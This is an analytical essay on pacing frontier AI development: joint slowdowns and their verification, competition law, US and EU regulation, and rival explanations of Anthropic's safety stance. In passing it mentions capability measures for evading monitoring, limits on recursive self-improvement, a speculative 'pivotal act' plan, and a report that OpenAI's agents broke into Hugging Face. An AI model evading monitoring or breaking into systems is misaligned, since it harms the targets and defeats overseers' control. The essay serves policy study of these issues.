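Kaplan would combine several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the danger than text prediction is, and a company would find it harder to game all of them at once. But a company that is over one limit and under two others could dispute which one counts. For now the companies can't compare their losses directly, because each uses its own code as the test. That is probably the easiest obstacle to remove, since Larsen and colleagues think an outsider could build a shared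 test set fairly easily.

### Would anyone keep to it?

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, described how a joint pause might work. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause related work too until adequate precautions were in place. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 93% of 51 experts agreed that a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

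Getting the other companies to stick to a slowdown is harder because of what game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows one company's monthly profit in an invented case with two identical companies.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 8 | 3 |
| **Company races** | 10 | 5 |

In any single month, each company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and earn 5 each, although each would earn 8 if both slowed down.

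If the agreement lasts a year, however, quick detection can make cheating unprofitable even without a fine. A company that keeps its word earns 8 a month for 12 months, or 96. One that cheats earns 10 a month until its rival finds out after *d* months, then 5 a month once both are racing, for a total of 60 + 5*d*. Cheating therefore earns 75 if the rival finds out after three months, but 100 if it takes eight.

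Fear of the consequences won't deter a company from cheating if a few months of secret progress would let it automate its research and stay ahead for good. Verification has to cover models still in development, and outsiders normally know very little about those. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

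METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic are the closest thing to such verification. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But unlike Anthropic, a bank can't send its supervisors away, and an agreement between companies would need evaluators with similar access at every one of them. The White House accord calls for an outside auditor at each company, but not for anyone to check that the companies' limits match.

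### Rivals who haven't signed

An agreement between American companies would also have to survive competition from developers outside it. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos by about eight months in hacking ability. If that gap is typical, American companies could slow down for a few months without losing the lead, but not for several years.

Trailing developers might not catch up with the leaders as fast as it seems, because some of them improve their models by distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's answers. If the strongest models improve more slowly, these developers have less to copy. Willison reports that Amodei wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation" but says Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models such as Mistral's. A limit could still apply to the developers of open-weight models, but only until they publish the weights.

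China and the United States made a small start in September, when they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline and also wants to keep American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Those controls could lengthen the American lead and so leave more room to slow down. But they also give China's government a reason to suspect that any limit the United States proposes is meant to keep China behind.

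### Is a joint slowdown legal?

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low prices would lead to unsafe work. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a customer or a smaller competitor could challenge the agreement on similar grounds. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

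The accord gives the companies a setting to discuss standards, but Mascellino mentions no exemption from competition law. A company can reduce the risk of breaking that law by setting its own limit and leaving others to copy it. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea in roughly these terms, as a measure that companies could use "individually". But limits that each company sets for itself are easier to abandon, and a contract with penalties for breaking it would look more like an agreement the law forbids.

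### What do the laws require?

A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid this problem, since the companies would not have to reach an agreement, and it could punish any company that exceeded the limit. Existing laws mainly require companies to publish documents, report incidents and, in Illinois, pay for audits. The state dates and deadlines below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

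| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
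| European Union, AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |

None of the state duties in the table lets an official hold back a model. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out the ban.

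California's law makes a company's own framework enforceable. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the state's attorney general takes it to court. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can avoid the penalty by withdrawing a commitment it would otherwise break. Anthropic complies with the law through its separate frontier compliance framework.

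European law is stricter. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The company makes that judgement first, but under the AI Act the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in Europe. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic if its third-quarter revenue continued at the same rate for a year. A fine that large could change a launch decision if officials were willing to impose it over a popular product.

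Laws also have to define which models they cover, and that has become harder. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. A large developer remains covered if it has trained any model above the line, but duties tied to a particular model may not apply to some of its best ones. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it should cover more of these models. One advantage of limiting perplexity or capability directly is that a company can't escape the limit by learning to do more with less computing.

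The US government has stopped AI releases without a law written for the purpose. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that export controls suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for weeks and that officials' findings delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These interventions show that a government can act quickly. But companies can't plan around them or count on rivals getting the same treatment, and a joint slowdown requires both.

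The politicians behind the state laws don't think publishing and reporting are enough. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three of those laws urged the companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' petition in August and asked for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". Although the companies want help from governments, some legislators want them to start without waiting for it.

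### Does asking cost anything?

A company that calls for everyone to slow down can look responsible while it keeps racing, for as long as somebody else refuses. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning this race and was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his essay. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all. A joint limit could also benefit the leading company by making it harder for rivals to catch up.

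This criticism fits the July statement, which obliged nobody to slow down, better than it fits some later actions. OpenAI published its loss curve, which showed competitors where it stood, and Anthropic then did the same. Anthropic also gave access to evaluators who can publish unwelcome conclusions, and it delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else.

In his November essay, Amodei asks for laws that would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals. The laws would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limits could be expensive for Anthropic if Mowshowitz is right that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan. A company that only wanted to look careful could have asked for something that mattered less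 to it. But Anthropic gives up much less by asking for a law than by obeying one, and the companies' private lobbying is better evidence of what they want than an essay.

The companies could answer the sceptics at little risk to themselves. OpenAI, for example, could publicly promise not to train below a specific loss until its monitoring passed a named test, provided that Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI accepted the same terms by a given date and let the same outsider check compliance. OpenAI would be bound only if the others accepted, so it would lose nothing if they refused. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy is conditional in a similar way, but Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions are met. The November proposals by Pachocki and by Altman and Brockman did not name a figure, a deadline or a judge.

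## Is the safety message sincere, a sales pitch or a justification for power?

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a signed public statement attacking the company's reputation for caution. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI might put too much power in a few hands or slip out of people's control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

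*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) makes three charges, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *'Not a safe AI company'*. They are that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to stock-market investors as a core advantage, that it "quietly" dropped its unilateral promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The second charge is true, though "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy and Kaplan discussed it with TIME. The other two need more examination.

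### Why opponents signed the same statement

More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. They also include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement whose members want AI built as fast as possible.

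The signatories share a fear of concentrated power. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, told Constantin that they disagree on almost everything but are all alarmed by a company that has come to regard "its own dominance" as good for everyone. The wording also helped unite them, because an accelerationist can read "self-serving regulation" as rules that would shut out smaller developers, while a safety researcher can read it as rules too weak to restrain Anthropic. If Anthropic lobbied for much stricter laws, some signatories would be delighted and others would be angrier than they are now.

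The long list of signatories shows how many people distrust Anthropic, but it adds little evidence about the company's conduct, because a mathematician or novelist usually knows no more about that than the general public. A few signatories also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts the open models that compete with Claude, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI.

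The statement's site lists about 90 signatories. Coxon, Adler and Mowshowitz are not among them, although all three have publicly criticised Anthropic. Their absence doesn't mean they refused to sign, since they may have signed later or never seen the text.

When Nolan wrote about Anthropic's split with the safety movement ten days later, a company spokesperson said that Anthropic had kept to its original vision of AI systems that "put safety and humans at the center". This general defence didn't directly address any of the three charges. Amodei's essay of November 30 comes closer to an answer, because it deals with the accusation of racing.

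### Five explanations

**A sincere bet.** Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in the constitution it wrote for Claude (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). The bet is that having careful developers at the frontier makes the world safer than it would be without them. Amodei wants Anthropic's example to change how the rest of the industry behaves. In his November essay, he denies that this race to the top means hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one.

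There is good evidence that people at Anthropic believe AI is dangerous. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, five years before the company existed. When Coxon resigned, two senior researchers who stayed supported parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10% within a decade, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Hubinger wrote this two months before a share sale, which makes it unlikely to be a sales pitch.

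Sincerely believing that AI is dangerous doesn't make Anthropic's strategy a good one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei's strategy works only if competent, moderately cautious companies can make AI safe. If the problem is harder than that, Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a safety standard that is still much too low.

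Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She argues that its policies have always focused on distant catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots do now, such as through ordinary errors. Criminals have already used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data.

The sales-pitch explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying. A reputation for caution attracts researchers, reassures corporate buyers and gives investors a reason to trust the management. A company with that reputation will tend to invest in visible precautions and neglect the rest. It will also soften its warnings for audiences that might find them off-putting. Soares gives an example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). In September, the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed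 that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and came no closer to an answer than saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". His own estimate of that chance has been between 10% and 25%.

**Competition.** Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to the summer of 2026 and led a research infrastructure team there. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that the company selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to compromise on safety when caution would mean losing the lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind.

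Zarkesh describes Anthropic's strategy as changing in steps. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. A critic in *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues more harshly that fundraising and competition influence practical decisions more than formal safety rules do.

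If competition is the main cause, Anthropic should give way when rivals press it and be more careful when it has money and a lead. The end of the 30-day data rule fits this pattern, because it came after OpenAI offered customers zero retention. But in the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused to give way even though OpenAI was ready to take the contract.

**Dominance as the public good.** Hendrycks and many of the signatories think Anthropic has come to treat its own success as a safety measure. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes what such a plan might be. Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. After that, it would let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 infers this from the company's behaviour,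 and Anthropic has not announced any such plan. CA23 gives arguments for the plan, including that hardly anyone else has a complete plan for lasting safety. But CA23 thinks it is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead would probably be less than a month.

This explanation and the sincere bet rest on the same calculation. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of coming first (an invented figure), taking part raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.4 × 20, or 8 percentage points. Taking part is then worth it if the extra pressure on rivals lowers that chance by less than 8 points.

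| Chance of a good outcome if Anthropic is first | If a rival is first | Gain from taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 8 points |
| 99% | 60% | about 16 points |
| 80% | 75% | 2 points |

The second row uses a guess by another commenter, Afterimage, that Amodei puts the risk at possibly under 1% if his own company gets there first. Someone who believed that could justify twice as much racing as someone who used RogerDearnaley's numbers. In the third row, rivals are nearly as careful, so very little racing is justified. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore harder to defend on safety grounds if it thinks well of OpenAI. This gives it a reason to think badly of its competitors, and Zarkesh believes it does.

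David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". According to Fortune (2026), this means using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. Baker, another critic in the article, describes a "maximalist" vision in which only Anthropic and the US government decide who gets access to very powerful AI.

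Anthropic's absence from a letter on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives this charge some support. The State of AI reports that 25 companies asked policymakers on July 24 to avoid premature restrictions on such models. Google and OpenAI joined the signatories, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline. Amodei denied ever seeking a ban. Free models threaten Anthropic's sales, which gave it a commercial reason not to sign. But a company worried only about safety might also have refused, because a developer can't recall a model's weights once they are public.

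The accusation of exaggeration has become harder to defend. In his June policy essay, Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the danger to computer systems was real. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People who dismissed the warnings about hacking as marketing were wrong, though these events don't prove the much bigger claim about extinction.

### Does Anthropic sell what it warns against?

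Anthropic is pursuing the AI self-improvement it warns about. It told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan. Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reprints, includes heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

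Anthropic also told the people it was selling shares to, in passages that Lansing quotes, that it had called for standards covering every developer, mainly on using AI to speed up AI research, so that AI's abilities "do not advance faster than the safety, alignment, and security practices" they need. It warned that such measures could change or delay its new models "or otherwise slow our growth". Buyers who read the filing learned that the company was trying to speed up research with AI, considered this dangerous and wanted the government to limit it.

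That weakens the suggestion of two-facedness only slightly, because securities law requires a company to disclose both its plans and the main risks to them. Lansing similarly argues that when Amodei publicly affirmed some of Coxon's concerns in September, denying the dangers would have been impossible because Anthropic already had a draft filing that confirmed them. The prospectus also uses more measured language than Hubinger does. It attributes the fear of catastrophe to "concerns" raised inside and outside the company, and presents the danger as dependent on a lack of "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures".

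The charge of recklessness is harder to answer. Anthropic can want a limit on everyone and keep racing until there is one without contradicting itself, just as a country can build missiles while negotiating a treaty to restrict them. But each improvement in Claude's ability to do research makes the limit more urgent and gives rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic's defence therefore depends on how hard it works for the limit.

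Amodei's proposed law would include speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, so its effect depends on how "full" is defined. If Claude leads 26% of development tasks today, that share could rise to 60% or 90% and the company could still say people were in charge. Without a definition that outsiders can apply, Anthropic could promote partial self-improvement to investors and warn the public about the full kind without the two ever conflicting.

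### What has Anthropic lobbied for?

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Lansing writes that Anthropic publicly opposed it, which describes the company's position in July 2024. Anthropic then asked for major changes, wanting the state to hold companies responsible for disasters instead of enforcing detailed rules before anything had gone wrong. Legislators adopted several of its requests, and in August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

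Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the law on safety frameworks and incident reports that took effect in 2026. Lansing calls it far weaker than SB 1047. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz prints in full, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed and was "not the limiting factor". He adds that supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company at the time. He also opposed a 2025 attempt in Congress to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal rules. That year OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.

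The most damaging episode came in October 2026, when journalists obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and let the Commerce Department use an independent evaluator's assessment to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards. According to a Politico report that Lansing cites, the government would have had to show an imminent risk that the model would kill more than 50 people.

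Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) answers point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Congress should override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard, and that some members would not vote for a bill without an override. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful test before anyone uses it. He took the risk threshold from California law and conceded that it was probably time to re-examine the threshold.

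Mowshowitz mainly objects that, under the draft, officials would have to persuade a judge before a model came down. He thinks the government should be able to take the model down first and let the company challenge the decision quickly in court. A developer would lose some weeks of sales to a mistaken block, but a mistaken release could do irreversible damage. The government's only view inside the company would also come from an evaluator whom the developer had probably chosen. Mowshowitz writes that this "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests". But he accepts that officials could abuse a power to block models, and they had already taken Fable 5 off the market without a proper procedure.

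Elsewhere Mowshowitz judges that the draft is stronger than a rival federal proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others, and that it is not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. By the end of November he had written that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on state powers and liability.

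| Proposal | What Anthropic did | How defenders read it | How critics read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Sought changes, then gave the amended bill mild support | It improved a flawed bill | It weakened the bill and never endorsed it |
| Ban on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | Opposed it | It defended regulation when that was unpopular | States were the likeliest source of rules it could live with |
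| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed it | It helped pass a law that binds it | The law mostly requires what it already did |
| Its own federal draft, 2026 | Circulated it, then promised changes | It was a realistic opening offer | It would have swapped state powers for a weak federal one |

CAIS is right that Anthropic sought to weaken SB 1047, and right to worry about the federal draft. But Anthropic supported more regulation in 2025 than OpenAI or Google did, so "lobbied to weaken AI safety bills" is an incomplete description of its record. Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture fits the record less well, because the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws fall on large developers and do little to keep start-ups out. A more plausible version of the accusation is that Anthropic favours laws requiring roughly what it already does. Such laws would bind less careful rivals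 while requiring little change from Anthropic, and could displease both safety campaigners and accelerationists.

### Which decisions separate the explanations?

Most of what Anthropic has done is consistent with more than one motive. The entries below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| What Anthropic did | Sincere bet | Branding | Competition | Dominance | Capture |
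|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the promise to pause | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No bearing |
| Gave up the 30-day data rule | Partly | Fits | Fits | Fits | No bearing |
| Refused the Pentagon's terms | Fits | Partly | Doesn't fit | Partly | No bearing |
| Declined to sign the open-weights letter | Fits | No bearing | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Gave METR's staff access without a veto over their risk analysis | Fits | Partly | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | No bearing |
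| Delayed training by six weeks | Fits | Partly | Doesn't fit | Partly | Doesn't fit |

The explanation that Anthropic sincerely believes the world needs it at the frontier fits almost all the evidence, but this is weak support because the explanation is hard to test. Someone with that belief can defend a sacrifice as proof of good faith and a concession as necessary to stay competitive.

The November training delay is the best single piece of evidence that the safety message is sincere, because no rule required it and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company moved staff to safety work from the teams that advance the frontier, which Rojas lists as reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. The delay did not affect the models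 already on sale, so the company gave up future ability but kept its current revenue.

A commenter called Archimedes asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Kaplan's charts give the suspicion some support because they include an unreleased model from November that was clearly better than anything Anthropic sold. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an insider would expose it. METR's embedded staff could probably settle the question by reporting whether the computing power reserved for pretraining sat idle, served customers or trained something else.

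Even a genuine delay doesn't rule out the dominance explanation, because CA23's version of the plan includes a pause that uses up the lead. A delay also doesn't satisfy people who think the danger is greater than Amodei does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement.

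The best way to tell a sincere bet from a wish for dominance would be to see whether the company accepts a limit that leaves a rival ahead. Anthropic has made conflicting statements on this. After the White House accord, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place" (quoted in Calvin's list). But Amodei wrote in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If the footnote is right, Anthropic could accept second place for the sake of a good agreement. OpenAI's old Charter clause was a promise of that kind, and Anthropic could make one too.

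OpenAI published its loss figures without any assurance that others would do the same, which Zarkesh called "a true olive branch". In the letter, Zarkesh warned that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any way of pacing AI, and that Anthropic itself might struggle to separate them from its competitive interests. Days later, Kaplan published three reasonable objections to OpenAI's measure, though he also released Anthropic's own figures. The test of Anthropic's sincerity will be whether it accepts an imperfect measure that happens to favour OpenAI.

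Other decisions would distinguish between the remaining explanations. If branding were the main motive, Anthropic would cut precautions that customers and reporters never see, such as monitoring of its internal models, before it cut visible ones. If competition were the main cause, it would keep an expensive safeguard once a law imposed the same cost on everyone. A company that wanted rules to drive out small rivals would oppose exempting them.

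### Does the motive matter?

A filter that blocks a request for help with a virus protects people equally well whether its designers wanted to save lives or win contracts. Outsiders who can see what a company did can judge the action without knowing the motive. Mowshowitz takes roughly this approach to Amodei's list of costly decisions, giving Anthropic credit even where he suspects it had other reasons. The list also includes refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

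Motive matters more for decisions nobody has seen yet. Anthropic's current safety policy leaves the most important judgements to the company, so outsiders have to predict how it will use that freedom. The explanations also call for different remedies. Inspections would deal with a company that cared mostly about appearances, and a law binding every developer would help one that competition was pushing into compromises. Neither would be enough for leaders who believed the world's safety depended on their winning, because they could follow every rule and still gather more power than anyone should have. Restraining them would take outsiders with the authority to overrule them.

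We may not be able to tell which problem Anthropic has by asking whether its leaders are sincere. Zarkesh was proud of the work at the time and recognised "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" only after leaving. Zarkesh writes that people who have built their identities around altruism find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful. If that describes the staff fairly, they could be sincere and still make the same decisions as a cynical company.

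Soares, writing as So8res, proposes a standard that can be applied without knowing anyone's motives. He is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would do it worse, but he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*" that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, Amodei's call for speed limits and embedded evaluators counts in his favour. His answer to Cooper and his company's first draft of a federal law count against him, because each was a missed chance to press for change with people who could help bring it about.
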